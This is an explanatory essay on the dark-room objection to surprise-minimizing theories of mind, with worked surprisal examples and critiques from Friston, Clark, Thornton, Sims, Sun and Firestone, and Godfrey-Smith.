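# The dark-room problem and whether surprise-minimizing agents seek control

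## What is the dark-room problem?

The dark-room problem is an objection to theories of mind in which everything an agent does serves to minimize surprise. Critics argue that an agent with no other aim should find the most predictable place within reach, such as a dark and silent room, and stay there. But animals forage, play and explore, and humans ride rollercoasters for the thrill. Either minimizing surprise is enough to explain this behavior, or something else drives it.

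Most of these theories come from neuroscience and are known as predictive processing. In these theories, the brain works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the error in its predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has taken the idea furthest with his free-energy principle, the claim that any system that persists can be described as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Much of the later argument goes back to that exchange.

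### Surprisal and free energy

"Surprise" here is a technical term for surprisal. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) defines the surprisal of an observation *o* as −ln P(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model assigns to it. Surprisal is zero for an observation that the model treats as certain, and it rises without limit as the probability falls toward zero. It is different from the feeling of surprise. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) borrows an example from Clark in which an elephant on stage at a magic show may astonish the audience but has only modest surprisal, because odd things are likely at magic shows.

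Entropy is average surprisal, so it measures how unpredictable a source of observations is. Its unit is the bit if the logarithm is base 2 and the nat, about 1.44 bits, if the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss.

The probabilities come from the agent's generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and the agent's own actions produce its observations. In an example from Da Costa and colleagues, the agent observes warmth from a heat source and has to infer the source's temperature, which is hidden. The agent's "beliefs" are probability distributions over such hidden states.

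In principle Bayes' rule gives the right belief, P(s|o), the probability of each hidden state *s* given what the agent has observed. In practice the rule requires P(o), and to get P(o) the agent would have to add up every combination of hidden states that might have produced the observation. For any realistic model that sum is out of reach. The agent therefore keeps an approximate belief, Q(s), and improves it by lowering the variational free energy F:

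F = KL[Q(s) || P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

The last term is surprisal. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the approximate belief is from the correct one. It is never negative, so F is never below surprisal. The agent can compute F without the unobtainable P(o), because the terms rearrange into the average, under Q, of ln Q(s) − ln P(o,s), and the generative model supplies P(o,s) directly.

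An agent can lower F through perception or action, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent's model has a heater on 80% of the time, with a 90% chance of a warm signal when it is on and 10% when it is off. A warm signal then has a probability of 0.74 and a cold one 0.26. The agent senses cold, which has a surprisal of 1.35 nats. If it still believes, at 80%, that the heater is on, F is 1.86. Revising that belief to the correct 31% lowers F to 1.35, which equals the surprisal, and perception cannot lower it further. Action can lower the surprisal itself by changing what the agent senses. If the agent gets the heater running and then senses warmth, the surprisal is only 0.30.

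Active inference is a theory and modelling method in which agents choose both beliefs and actions by minimizing free energy. In the dialogue, Friston credits the account of perception to others, from Hermann von Helmholtz's "unconscious inference" in the nineteenth century to the predictive-coding models of the 1990s, and presents the extension to action as the new contribution. In Sims's description of the theory, the brain produces a movement by predicting the bodily sensations the movement would cause, and the body's reflexes then make the prediction true. Meanwhile, the brain gives low precision to incoming evidence that the limb has not moved yet. Precision is the confidence attached to a prediction or signal, which determines how far it yields to contrary evidence. Walking to the cafeteria works the same way on a larger scale, driven by predictions of the sights and sounds along the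 route.

### The objection

A theory of perception alone has no dark-room problem, because it has no view on where an agent should go. The trouble starts with action. Put in steps, the argument is this:

1. Everything an agent does serves to minimize surprisal.
2. Surprisal is lowest, on average, where sensory signals vary least.
3. In a dark, silent, unchanging room, sensory signals hardly vary at all.
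4. So an agent that could reach such a room would go there and stay.
5. Real animals do not do this, and one that did would starve without leaving offspring.
6. So minimizing surprisal cannot be all that drives what animals do.

A numerical example illustrates step 2. If the signal in the room never changes, it has a probability of 1, so its surprisal and the entropy are both 0 bits. If there are four equally likely signals outside, each has a surprisal of −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits, and the entropy is also 2 bits. An agent that minimizes the raw entropy of its senses therefore stays in the room. It would stay even if one of the four signals came up 97% of the time and the others 1% each, because the entropy outside would still be about 0.24 bits, and entropy can't fall below the room's 0 bits. Entropy depends only on the signals' probabilities, so the result would be the same if one of the signals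 were the smell of food.

Friston denies step 2, arguing that surprisal depends on what the agent expects under its model, and most animals do not expect to be in a dark room. A critic can accept this and still ask, as Thornton did, where those expectations came from.

The other step a defender might give up is step 1. If the theory includes separate drives or rewards, hunger makes the animal leave the room and the problem doesn't arise. But ambitious forms of predictive processing leave these out, and Klein's short unpublished note *Predictive Processing* (2020) traces the dark-room problem to that omission. On Klein's account, the signals that travel up the brain's hierarchy carry only prediction error, which makes coding efficient, and the theory has no separate desires, drives or reward signals. Adding them would solve the problem, but as Sims points out, predictive processing was attractive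 because it would explain perception and action with one mechanism. A theory with a second mechanism for motivation loses that advantage.

Anyone in a dark room would eventually leave to eat, but Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that this does not solve the problem. The progress of hunger in an empty room is very easy to predict, so it still needs explaining why minimizing prediction error would make a hungry person leave. They also doubt that activities such as dancing, reading poetry and giving to charity all pay off later in better predictions. It would take some argument to show that each of these gives a person a more accurate model of the world.

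The worry has a mechanical forerunner in the homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed in 1948. It had four linked units, each with a swinging magnet, and was designed to keep certain "essential variables" within bounds. Whenever one of them went out of bounds, the machine rewired itself at random until it reached a stable arrangement. Ashby wondered whether a mobile version could seek out light. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes one that Battle built, a small two-motor robot with four photocells. It checked its variables about every three seconds and counted an arrangement as stable if it lasted a minute. In one of the many stable arrangements it found, the robot circled the lamp in reverse every 6.7 seconds. In many others, which Battle calls degenerate, it merely spun on the spot, and he notes that staying still is often the easiest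 way to keep the light level constant. The homeostat had no generative model and computed no probabilities, so it doesn't test Friston's theory, but it shows how easily a machine that only has to keep a variable steady can succeed by doing almost nothing.

### Thornton's dilemma

In the dialogue, Thornton also raises a more basic objection than the dark room itself. He imagines a man who arrives at a football match and finds the players all running round the edge of the pitch. The man is surprised, but he would not be if he decided he was at an athletics meeting. How surprising the scene is depends on his interpretation. An agent that reduces surprise will therefore behave sensibly only if it already measures surprise with a suitable model. Using surprise reduction to explain how the agent got that model would be circular.

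The probabilities could simply be the frequencies with which different sensory data arrive, without any interpretation of the data. The agent in the arithmetic above uses probabilities of this kind. It will head for the least stimulating place it can find or, more simply, block out its senses where it is.

So the theorist has two options, and Thornton thinks both are bad. If the theorist can assume any model of the world, they can find one on which any given behaviour reduces surprise, which makes the theory true by definition. If they can't assume a model, the theory has content but predicts something absurd.

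He supports the point with four imaginary camera robots built to film a football match. All of them minimize surprise, but each assigns probabilities in its own way, and each now detects a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its image. MIN1 models the physics of light and solid objects. Pink is a little unlikely in a stadium, so it moves about to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. MIN2 models the statistics of the whole image, in which a blob is nothing unusual, so it does nothing. MIN3 models the texture of neighbouring pixels, by which smooth pink is improbable, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, its equivalent of the dark room. MIN4 models the world much as a person would, so it recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. An observer who knows that a robot minimizes surprise can therefore predict almost nothing about what it will do unless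 he also knows its model.

Clark was less worried by the robots. He replied that if they had to compete to survive, selection would eliminate the silly ways of measuring surprise, so the choice of model is much more constrained than Thornton makes it look. Friston went further and claimed that, for a given environment, exactly one model has the lowest average free energy, and selection would favour it. Clark disagreed, because a wood is home to many creatures, each adapted in its own way, and he found it hard to see what it would mean for one of them to be the best. Friston's claim depends on which niche the animal is competing in and what period the average covers, and Clark could find neither in the principle.

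Friston answered that an animal's job is to keep free energy low over time, "nothing more, and nothing less", and that one could in principle rank woodland creatures by the entropy of their sensory states, with lower ranks for those that keep it low only briefly. But a tick that waits for months on a stem would seem to rank above a fox, which is close to the original objection. Natural selection surely constrains the models that animals have, but then much of the explanation comes from facts about which animals survived and how. Thornton objected that the principle depends on those facts but does not supply them.

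Friston openly accepts the charge of tautology in his part of the paper he wrote with Thornton and Clark. He says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and that this tautology is deliberate, like the one in natural selection, where an animal is here because it was fit and counts as fit because it is here. He grants that it is a truism that agents frequent unsurprising states, but says the free-energy principle is meant to explain how the truism comes about. For example, he says it explains why organisms perceive at all, since an agent has to infer the causes of its sensations to keep its free energy low. Thornton is not persuaded, because if lower surprise is what makes for a longer life, he cannot see why a particular way of putting a bound on surprise should matter. He and Friston do agree that the way to make progress is to build working models and see how they behave.

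### Three worries in one

The debate keeps repeating itself partly because "the dark-room problem" refers to several objections. Sims separates three of them and shows how answering one tends to raise the next.

A familiar worry is that if minimizing surprise does not lead an agent into the dark room, theorists must explain which niche it does end up in and why. They usually appeal to the agent's model, which reflects the surroundings to which its species has adapted.

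The remaining worry, about exploration, is that an agent that seeks the conditions it expects may avoid the dark room and still lead a very dull life. Sims takes his examples from the cognitive scientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. Should the first amphibian out of the water have dived back in? Should a wolf that finds a sudden glut of deer eat only its usual amount? Should someone who has been poor all her life turn down a winning lottery ticket because wealth is so improbable for her? What is good for an animal often differs from what is probable for it, and this is hard for a theory that replaces desires with expectations to explain. Play and curiosity raise the same worry, though defenders explain curiosity by arguing that an agent can reduce its uncertainty by going to look.

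A defender can answer Gershman and Daw by supposing that evolution gave us deeper expectations. On this view, the poor woman takes the ticket because, at some level, she expects to be fed and to have resources. But this reply raises the worry that the theory is empty, because no behaviour can count against it if theorists can add whatever deep expectation would produce the behaviour they have just observed.

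How damaging that is depends on what one wants the theory to do. Sims reports the standard defence that natural selection also seems true by definition but is still respectable science. The comparison only partly answers the objection. A biologist can measure a finch's beak in one season and count its surviving chicks in the next, and the two measurements might be unrelated. A free-energy theorist's prediction can fail in the same way if he writes down the animal's model before watching what it does. If he instead infers the model from the behaviour afterwards, he has redescribed the behaviour in a way that may be useful but could not have been wrong.

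The three worries also become harder to answer together as the theory's scope grows. Sims finds a range of positions. The narrowest uses predictive processing to explain some perception and movement, and a broader one uses it to explain everything the brain does. The broadest, the free-energy principle, covers all living things and evolution as well. Including evolution gives theorists plenty to draw on when they say which niche an animal expects, but the wider the claim, the harder it is to name anything it rules out.

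### A description and a design

The dark-room objection applies differently to two claims that go by similar names. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish a principle, which follows from general assumptions about living systems, from a process theory, which is a hypothesis about the computations a brain might carry out. They call both "active inference", but it is less confusing to use "free-energy principle" for the general description and "active inference" for the theory of how agents work and the method of building them.

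The description assumes that the system persists, meaning that it returns to a characteristic range of states after a disturbance. It also assumes that the system has a boundary, a set of variables through which everything inside it interacts with everything outside, as a human body does through its skin. Da Costa and colleagues say that one can then treat the system's inner states as if they encoded beliefs about the outside world, and treat changes in those states as lowering free energy. This applies to a bacterium as much as to a person, and it does not require that anything inside the bacterium calculates free energy or that the bacterium tries to do anything.

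The dark room poses little threat to the claim that whatever lasts can be described as avoiding surprise. Some animals do live in caves, as Friston points out in the dialogue, and the description fits them as well as it fits a swallow. Whether an animal leaves the room or stays, its behavior is no evidence against the claim, so nobody can use the description alone to predict what a creature will do next. The claim is about things that have lasted, and it does not establish that a particular agent will act to make its world less surprising.

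An active-inference agent, by contrast, has a designer. In the simplest version that Da Costa and colleagues describe, the designer writes one table of the observations each hidden state tends to produce, another of how each action changes the hidden states, and the agent's initial beliefs. The designer also sets the agent's prior preferences, which are the probabilities it assigns in advance to its future observations and which serve as its targets. The agent then updates its beliefs by lowering variational free energy and compares plans by expected free energy, a related score that also rewards gaining information.

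One can simulate a surprise-minimizing agent in a dark room and see whether it leaves. Baltieri and Buckley (2019) used a simulated agent in this way in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. They attribute most of the paradox to an old assumption in cognitive science that an agent should have an accurate model of its world. Whether or not they are right about that, an experiment can now settle the question for a given agent with a given set of numbers in its probability tables. Those numbers matter a good deal. If a designer puts nearly all of the preferred probability on darkness, the agent will tend to stay in the dark, and nothing in the mathematics makes this an error.

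## Does an animal stay out of dark rooms because it expects a richer life?

Friston replies that a dark room is unsurprising only to an animal that expects to be in one. In the dialogue he distinguishes two quantities that critics tend to confuse. H(s) is the entropy of the sensory signals, *s*, taken on their own, and it is lowest where the signals vary least. H(s|m) is the average surprisal of those signals under the agent's model, *m*, so it depends on what the agent expects as well as what it senses. Going into a dark room lowers H(s), but the free-energy principle is about H(s|m), which may well go up.

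### The room again, with a model

In the earlier arithmetic, the agent took its probabilities from how often each signal occurred wherever it was. Here it instead uses the same model everywhere, which assigns darkness a probability of 0.05 and each of the four outside signals 0.2375. In the dark room, the agent senses darkness every time, with a surprisal of −log₂(0.05), or 4.32 bits. Outside, each signal has a surprisal of −log₂(0.2375), or 2.07 bits. The outside signals vary more but are less surprising under this model, so the agent leaves the room.

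The gap between the two quantities is another Kullback-Leibler divergence:

H(s|m) = H(s) + KL[actual signals || expected signals]

This comes to 0 + 4.32 = 4.32 bits for the room and 2 + 0.07 = 2.07 bits for the outside. Someone who looks only at H(s) misses the second term.

An agent that expects a richer life may still stay in the dark room. It leaves only if darkness is less probable than a typical signal outside, and an agent that expects a rich life spreads its probability over many signals. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely signals outside instead of four. The agent still gives a 95% probability to being outside and 5% to darkness, but each outside signal now gets only 0.95%, which has a surprisal of 6.72 bits. Darkness still has a surprisal of only 4.32 bits, so the agent goes into the room and stays there.

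A later version of the reply avoids this result. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, score each of an agent's plans by the divergence between the outcomes the plan would probably bring and the outcomes the agent believes it will attain. This equals the average surprisal minus the entropy of the outcomes. In the world with a hundred signals, going outside scores 6.72 − 6.64, or about 0.07 bits, and staying in the room scores 4.32 − 0, or 4.32 bits. The agent picks the plan with the lower score, so it leaves, and it would do so whenever it gave darkness a probability below one half.

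This objective differs from minimizing average surprisal because it gives credit for variety, and in the example the two favor opposite choices. Schwartenbeck and colleagues, including Friston, still describe it as minimizing surprise, and they call the dark-room problem a "misapprehension" about what that word means. Their point has some merit, but a critic could fairly ask which of the two quantities "surprise" refers to. The conflict between the objectives also depends on what counts as one signal. If the model only distinguishes light from dark, and gives light a probability of 95%, both objectives favor going outside.

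### Where the expectations come from

In Friston's answer, evolution gives an animal its initial expectations, learning adjusts them over a lifetime, and perception applies them from moment to moment. He also counts the body as part of the animal's model. For example, the wavelengths a photoreceptor responds to amount to an assumption about the light the animal will encounter.

Friston cites cave-dwelling animals, which he calls troglophiles, as evidence that an animal's model can also lead it to stay in the dark. If the agent in the example had a model suited to a cave, with a probability of 0.8 for darkness and 0.05 for each of the four outside signals, its surprise would be 0.32 bits in the room and 4.32 bits outside. It would then stay in the room under the same rule as before. Clark adds that the dark place would also need to contain food.

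Friston connects this with a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, who built the homeostat. According to the theorem, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. An animal that keeps itself alive in a cave must therefore in some sense be a model of the cave. So dark-room agents can exist only where a body can survive indefinitely in the dark, which is Friston's deliberate tautology again. A biologist could not use this tautology to decide whether to look in a cave for a beetle she had never seen.

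Schwartenbeck and colleagues cite people's aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of innate expectations. Someone shut in a dark room would therefore find the feeling of starvation surprising, even though the room itself is highly predictable. This answers Sun and Firestone's point about predictable hunger only if "surprising" means improbable given a standing expectation of being fed.

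Experience also must not overturn the agent's expectation. Suppose the agent in the example treats its original model as a tally of 100 earlier signals and adds each new signal to it. If someone locks the agent in the room, then after 19 dark moments its model makes darkness more probable than any outside signal, and from then on staying is the less surprising choice. Friston's own illustration has the same feature. He compares a dark room to a football ground that a fan finds empty, and says the fan will be surprised until he finds an explanation, such as having come a day early. But that explanation removes the surprise while the fan is still there.

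Schwartenbeck and colleagues deal with this by stipulating that the agent's beliefs about which states it will end up in are fixed and do not depend on what it senses. Whether such a belief is still a prediction or is really a desire is a separate dispute.

### The charge of triviality

Sun and Firestone accept that an agent that predicts it will not linger in dark rooms can reduce its prediction error by leaving one. But they think this reply works too easily, and they compare it with an argument from the 1950s.

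The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement, roughly the rewarding consequences of past behavior, could account for all of human behavior. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), the linguist Noam Chomsky listed ordinary things that people do without any apparent reward. They talk to themselves when alone, play music in private and, as children, imitate the noises of cars and airplanes. Skinner explained such behavior as self-reinforcement, meaning that people do these things because they find them rewarding. Chomsky replied that this explanation is probably false if it means anything definite, and that otherwise it is true of any behavior. Saying that a man reads the books he likes because he finds it reinforcing adds nothing to saying that he reads the books he likes.

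Sun and Firestone raise the same dilemma for "self-prediction". If it is a definite claim about what people predict, it looks doubtful, since few of us seem to have any view about how long we linger in rooms. Or it might be a formula that fits everything, so that we dance because we predict we won't stay still, and give to charity because we predict we will do good deeds. They quote a paper by Micah Allen and Friston in which people seek company because the brain has a prior that brains don't like to be alone.

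The comparison is a good one, and it suggests how the theory could avoid the problem. "Reinforcement" has a clear meaning when an experimenter controls the food and can withhold it, but loses that meaning when the only evidence that humming is reinforcing is that the person hums. Similarly, "prediction" has a clear meaning when an experimenter can change what a subject expects and observe the effect, but a much less clear one when the only evidence that a person predicted leaving the room is that she left.

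Klein adds that Chomsky came to recognize that a formal theory of which sentences are permissible was not enough, because several such theories might fit the same sentences, and the right one also had to be true of the biology. Klein thinks predictive processing has to meet the same standard. Even a mathematically exact description of what an animal does would not show that its brain works by prediction error.

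Klein considers a person who opens the front door and finds an elephant. If the error signal that reaches the higher levels of the brain is a bare "wrong", they have to guess again and again. If the signal is detailed enough to identify the elephant at once, the brain might as well have sent a description of the elephant. On this theory, the brain therefore has to trade speed against the amount of information sent, and an animal facing a lion has little time for guessing. Klein doesn't claim that the trade is always a bad one, and he lists cases in motor control and vision where it works well. He argues that brains have limits of space, speed and energy that researchers can measure. Claims about how a brain manages within those limits could turn out to be wrong, unlike the claim that "she predicted that she would leave".

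### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark's 2020 reply to Sun and Firestone, *Controlled Optimism*, argues that an agent's predictions about itself have to be optimistic. In a famine, a person's body keeps predicting an adequate level of glucose. If this prediction simply followed the evidence, she would come to expect starvation, and no error would remain to drive her search for food. Because the prediction stays the same, the error persists until she finds something to eat. The predictions must also be realistic enough for the agent to fulfill through action, since repeated failure lowers its confidence in later predictions.

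When a prediction conflicts with the evidence, precision determines which one changes. On this account, some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. A child who thinks she is very good at math and then does badly at it may revise that prediction, which then becomes an ordinary belief instead of a goal.

This lets Van de Cruys and colleagues answer a problem that Sun and Firestone took from Klein. If people drink because they have an unshakeable prediction that they drink when thirsty, it is hard to see how anyone could fast or go on hunger strike. One could add exceptions for fasts, strikes and unsafe water, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, and a prediction with enough exceptions merely lists what people do. Van de Cruys and colleagues say instead that a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily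 have more precision than her bodily ones. This explanation is better than a list of exceptions because the same mechanism covers all the cases, but it still needs a way to measure precision other than by seeing whether she eats.

Their best evidence comes from studies of placebo pain relief in which experimenters changed how confident subjects were that relief was coming. The relief varied with the confidence, and the effects of expecting relief reached as far down as the spinal cord. This is the right kind of evidence because the experimenter sets the expectation before measuring the response, so the studies could have found that expectation made no difference. But they are about pain, and nobody has done an equivalent study of leaving a dull room.

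Van de Cruys and colleagues make two points about triviality. The first is that ordinary explanations are circular too, such as "she gave to charity since she wanted to be charitable." Sun and Firestone more or less grant this, though sharing a fault with its rival doesn't help a theory. The second and more important point is that the theory becomes "highly testable" once someone specifies an organism and its niche. That means stating the organism's bodily and neural structure, its capabilities, and its initial expectations about the states it should be in, given what it needs to stay alive. Everything else must then follow from the attempt to minimize prediction error over the long term.

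Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* describes a case that challenges this claim, if the claim is taken literally. Their "Homeostatic Room" is a dark room with a drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. It meets every expectation that comes from staying alive, yet most people would still want to leave.

People may also expect to see friends and go hiking, as a defender can say, but those expectations do not follow from what a human body needs to survive. If they come from learning, someone should be able to work out from a record of a person's history what she now expects, and predict when she will leave the room. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe the learning that would make this possible, but they don't derive such a prediction or name a result that would count against their view. Their reply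 therefore shows how the theory could answer the charge of triviality, but not that it has done so for the behavior in dispute.

Some defenders of the free-energy principle say it doesn't need to be falsifiable because it is a framework, and frameworks can't be falsified. Sun and Firestone answer that reinforcement wasn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but people could and did test the thesis that reinforcement accounts for everything we do.

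The appeal to optimism also has trouble explaining how people respond to gloomy predictions. Someone going out for the evening may predict that she will drink too much, and so take less cash and ask her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions fulfil themselves through action, hers should make her drink more, and her friends, who now predict it too, should encourage her. A defender could separate what she forecasts from the outcome she holds fixed as a target, as the designers of active-inference agents do with prior preferences. That resolves the case, but only by admitting that forecasting something and aiming at it are different.

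Fisher and Hohwy (2024) accept the underlying theory but dislike the word "optimism". In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, they point out that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would count as optimistic by the same standard, since it too expects to end up in its characteristic states, however gloomy those are. They would keep the word for the bias that psychologists study, in which people and many other animals overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones.

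They explain why the agent leaves differently. They say that nothing stays in order forever, and that an agent knows this at some level. The longer it sits in the dark, the less certain it becomes that the room is still safe. Eventually it moves on, in the optimistic belief that somewhere else will keep it safe a little longer.

Declining trust would explain why an agent grows restless in a place where nothing has gone wrong, which the Homeostatic Room seems to require. But it would explain leaving any other place equally well. An agent in a sunny meadow should also grow uneasy, and perhaps try the dark room, and a cave animal should be as restless as any other. To predict each agent's behavior correctly, Fisher and Hohwy would have to specify how fast its trust declines in each place, and those rates would need the same independent support as the expectations they replace.

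### The spider and the coral

Everyone in the exchange so far treats survival as the ultimate source of an animal's expectations. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith instead considers an animal that could survive well in its dark room but should leave anyway. He presents the case in *Living on Earth* (2024) and in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), a short commentary on an article by the neuroscientist Anil Seth.

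A male funnel-web spider spends almost all his life in a den, where he ambushes passing prey. According to Godfrey-Smith, he can live this way for decades. But no female will come to him, so to mate he has to go out, where he faces many uncertainties. Staying in the den avoids surprises, but only males that sometimes choose the more surprising option will leave descendants.

Friston tends to link survival and reproduction, but the spider must behave differently to have offspring than to live longer. In the dialogue, Friston sums up his principle as "avoid surprises and you will last longer", and he mentions with apparent sympathy the view that fitness and low free energy are the same thing. Hunger cannot explain the spider's behavior as it does the human's, because the spider in the den is well fed.

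Many corals reproduce by releasing large numbers of eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, in response to environmental cues. Fertilization can follow if a coral's timing matches that of others of its species, but otherwise the effort is wasted. The coral never finds out which happened, so Godfrey-Smith argues that a well-timed release doesn't give it a smoother flow of sensations later, and that what makes the timing better has nothing to do with the coral's own surprisal.

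He considers the reply that the result shows up in the population, because genes for good timing become more common. He thinks "prediction" is then only a metaphor, and he credits another philosopher, Paul Griffiths, with the point that this view doesn't constrain what any individual does. It also doesn't help to appeal to evolutionary models in which selection favors strategies whose success varies little. Those models are sound, but a risky strategy can still win if its successes are big enough. The number of offspring of a spider that never leaves home doesn't vary at all, because it is always zero.

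In *Being You* (2021), Seth answers the dark-room problem by arguing that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. If an animal sits still in the dark, its blood sugar will drift from the expected level, so it has to move to keep that level steady. This is a good answer for a hungry mammal. But Seth was writing about dark rooms in general, before Godfrey-Smith published the spider case, and his answer does not extend easily to that case because, as Godfrey-Smith says, reproduction is not a matter of keeping something the same. In his online notes to the book, Godfrey-Smith also questions the step about blood sugar. It may drift from the level the animal prefers, but that need not be the level the animal expects.

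The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh offers a more recent defense in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026), a review of the textbook of that title by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. He quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that the way to reduce surprise would be to stay in a dark room, and argues that this criticism is mistaken because an animal minimizes the discrepancy between the world and its own model. What is surprising therefore depends on the species and the individual. Lundh says that humans have evolved a model that includes a preference for light, so the first thing a person does in a dark room is turn on the lamp.

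Friston originally replied that an animal stays out of dark rooms because it expects a richer life, and this reply exposes a gap in Godfrey-Smith's argument. When Godfrey-Smith says that another day at home reduces surprises, he seems to mean that it reduces the variety of the spider's sensations, H(s). He doesn't consider a male whose model changes at maturity, so that it gives a high probability to open ground and the scent of a female. That spider would find the den surprising. A coral could likewise inherit a strong expectation that it releases its eggs when a certain cue arrives, and it could act on that expectation without having to learn the outcome.

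Lundh does not discuss the spider or the coral. His reply could cover them only by adding the expectations just described, and he gives no reason to think that spiders or corals have them. He is also uneasy about some of what the defense requires. He doubts that bacteria have beliefs about what is likely, as the textbook's account of optimism seems to imply, and he holds that preferences cannot be reduced to beliefs at all. He concludes that the theory needs a much more detailed understanding of generative models. For the spider, that would mean finding out whether a mature male's nervous system compares the den with some expected scene and acts on the difference, or whether maturity simply makes him start walking. Watching males leave the den can't settle this, because they would leave on the same night in either case.

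## Are these expectations goals under another name?

A spider that leaves its den because it expects to be on open ground behaves just like one that wants to leave. If the expectation is only the desire renamed, active inference has not eliminated final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. Defenders reply that the change is more than a new name, because one kind of state now fills the roles that psychologists used to divide between belief and desire.

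### Thirst as a prediction

On the ordinary account, a woman drinks because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will quench it. Neither the desire nor the belief alone would get her to the tap. Clark replaces both with one prediction. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, he treats the desire for a glass of water as a prediction that one is drinking a glass of water now. The prediction is false, so it keeps producing error signals until she fetches the water and drinks it.

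They would also stop if she predicted that she was not drinking after all. Sun and Firestone point out that this may well be easier, since she wouldn't have to find water. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire moves a person to change the world to fit the desire. If there is only one kind of state, something has to make it work like a desire when she is thirsty and like a belief when she is checking whether it's raining. *Born to Act*, a preprint that tries to account for desire within active inference, acknowledges the criticism that a theory of believers can't explain creatures moved by desire, because desires don't correspond neatly to beliefs.

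Klein's point about predictable hunger, which Sun and Firestone adopt, makes the puzzle harder. If a person correctly predicts that he will get hungrier, no prediction error makes him get up and eat, so he needs another prediction that the facts cannot change. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to lead to any particular action, and the more specific "I drink water when I'm thirsty" conflicts with Klein's examples of fasts and hunger strikes.

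### How fast an expectation gives way

A little evidence can be enough to change an expectation. Suppose the agent from the earlier arithmetic starts with a total count of 20 instead of 100, with 1 for darkness and 4.75 for each of the four outside signals. The starting probabilities are unchanged. Someone then shuts the agent in the room, as before.

| Dark moments so far | Probability of darkness | Surprisal of darkness (bits) | Surprisal of each outside signal (bits) |
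|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 4.32 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.39 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.87 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.26 | 2.34 |

After four dark moments, the agent prefers the dark room because it has correctly learned that its experience now includes a lot of darkness.

A larger tally only delays the change. The agent with a tally of 100 held out for 19 moments, and one with a tally of a million would hold out for about 187,500, or 52 hours at one signal per second. That agent would also be very slow to notice any other change in its surroundings. The score that Schwartenbeck and colleagues proposed, which gives credit for variety, doesn't help much either. With it, the agent with a tally of 20 switches to the room at the 19th dark moment instead of the fourth.

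So the reply that animals expect a richer life works only if those expectations resist evidence, even though the animal otherwise learns from evidence quickly. Designers of active-inference agents achieve this by separating preferences from beliefs. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes an agent whose beliefs about where each plan would lead change as it learns, while its prior preferences stay as the designer set them. These look very much like beliefs and desires, each with a single direction of fit.

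### Precision and the direction of fit

Van de Cruys and colleagues think that one kind of state is enough. They say that a prediction's direction of fit is "a constant negotiation", and that precision largely determines whether the prediction or the signal changes. In a hypothetical case, the brain predicts a blood-glucose level of 5 units and a signal from the body indicates 3. The standard rule for combining the two estimates weights each by its precision. If they are equally precise, the brain settles on 4, halfway between them. If the prediction is nine times as precise, the brain settles on 4.8. Most of the mismatch with the signal then remains, and eating is the way to remove it.

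The high precision gets the direction right, but it also makes the brain estimate that its glucose is nearly normal when the signal indicates a shortage. This may not matter for a movement, since in Sims's description the brain discounts the evidence that a limb hasn't moved only until the limb moves. But a famine can last for months, and an animal deciding how far to travel for food needs to know how hungry it really is. A theorist could put the estimate at one level of the brain's hierarchy and the target at another, but the two would then again be separate states with different functions.

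High precision doesn't by itself make a prediction a goal, either. A prisoner may be certain that she will wake up in her cell tomorrow without wanting to. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that what counts is confidence that one can reach the expected state through one's own actions, but the prisoner has that too, since she only has to stay put. They also say that the generative model includes expectations about when to resolve an error by acting and when to revise the prediction instead. That could separate the prisoner from the thirsty woman by marking some predictions as ones to act on, which is roughly what people mean by a desire.

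Defenders of surprise minimization are not persuaded by this kind of complaint, because they think the traditional account is the one that is hard to test. It posits beliefs and desires without specifying how the two interact with the rest of the system. Defenders can also describe planning without a separate faculty of desire. The agent assumes that it will observe the favorable outcome, then infers which behavior would most reliably have produced it. This simplifies the mathematics, but the agent still has to start from a particular outcome, just as a conventional planner starts from a goal.

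Klein's 2020 note gives a reason to doubt that brains produce motivation in this way. A system that works by correcting errors has to wait for an error. Conant and Ashby, whose theorem Friston cites, called this method of regulation "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and Klein reads them as suggesting that pre-emptive control evolved to overcome its limits. A defender can reply that an active-inference agent plans ahead, so it can eat before its glucose falls. Klein does think some error-driven systems work well, but one of them, learning from reward prediction errors, requires a reward, which ambitious forms of predictive processing leave out.

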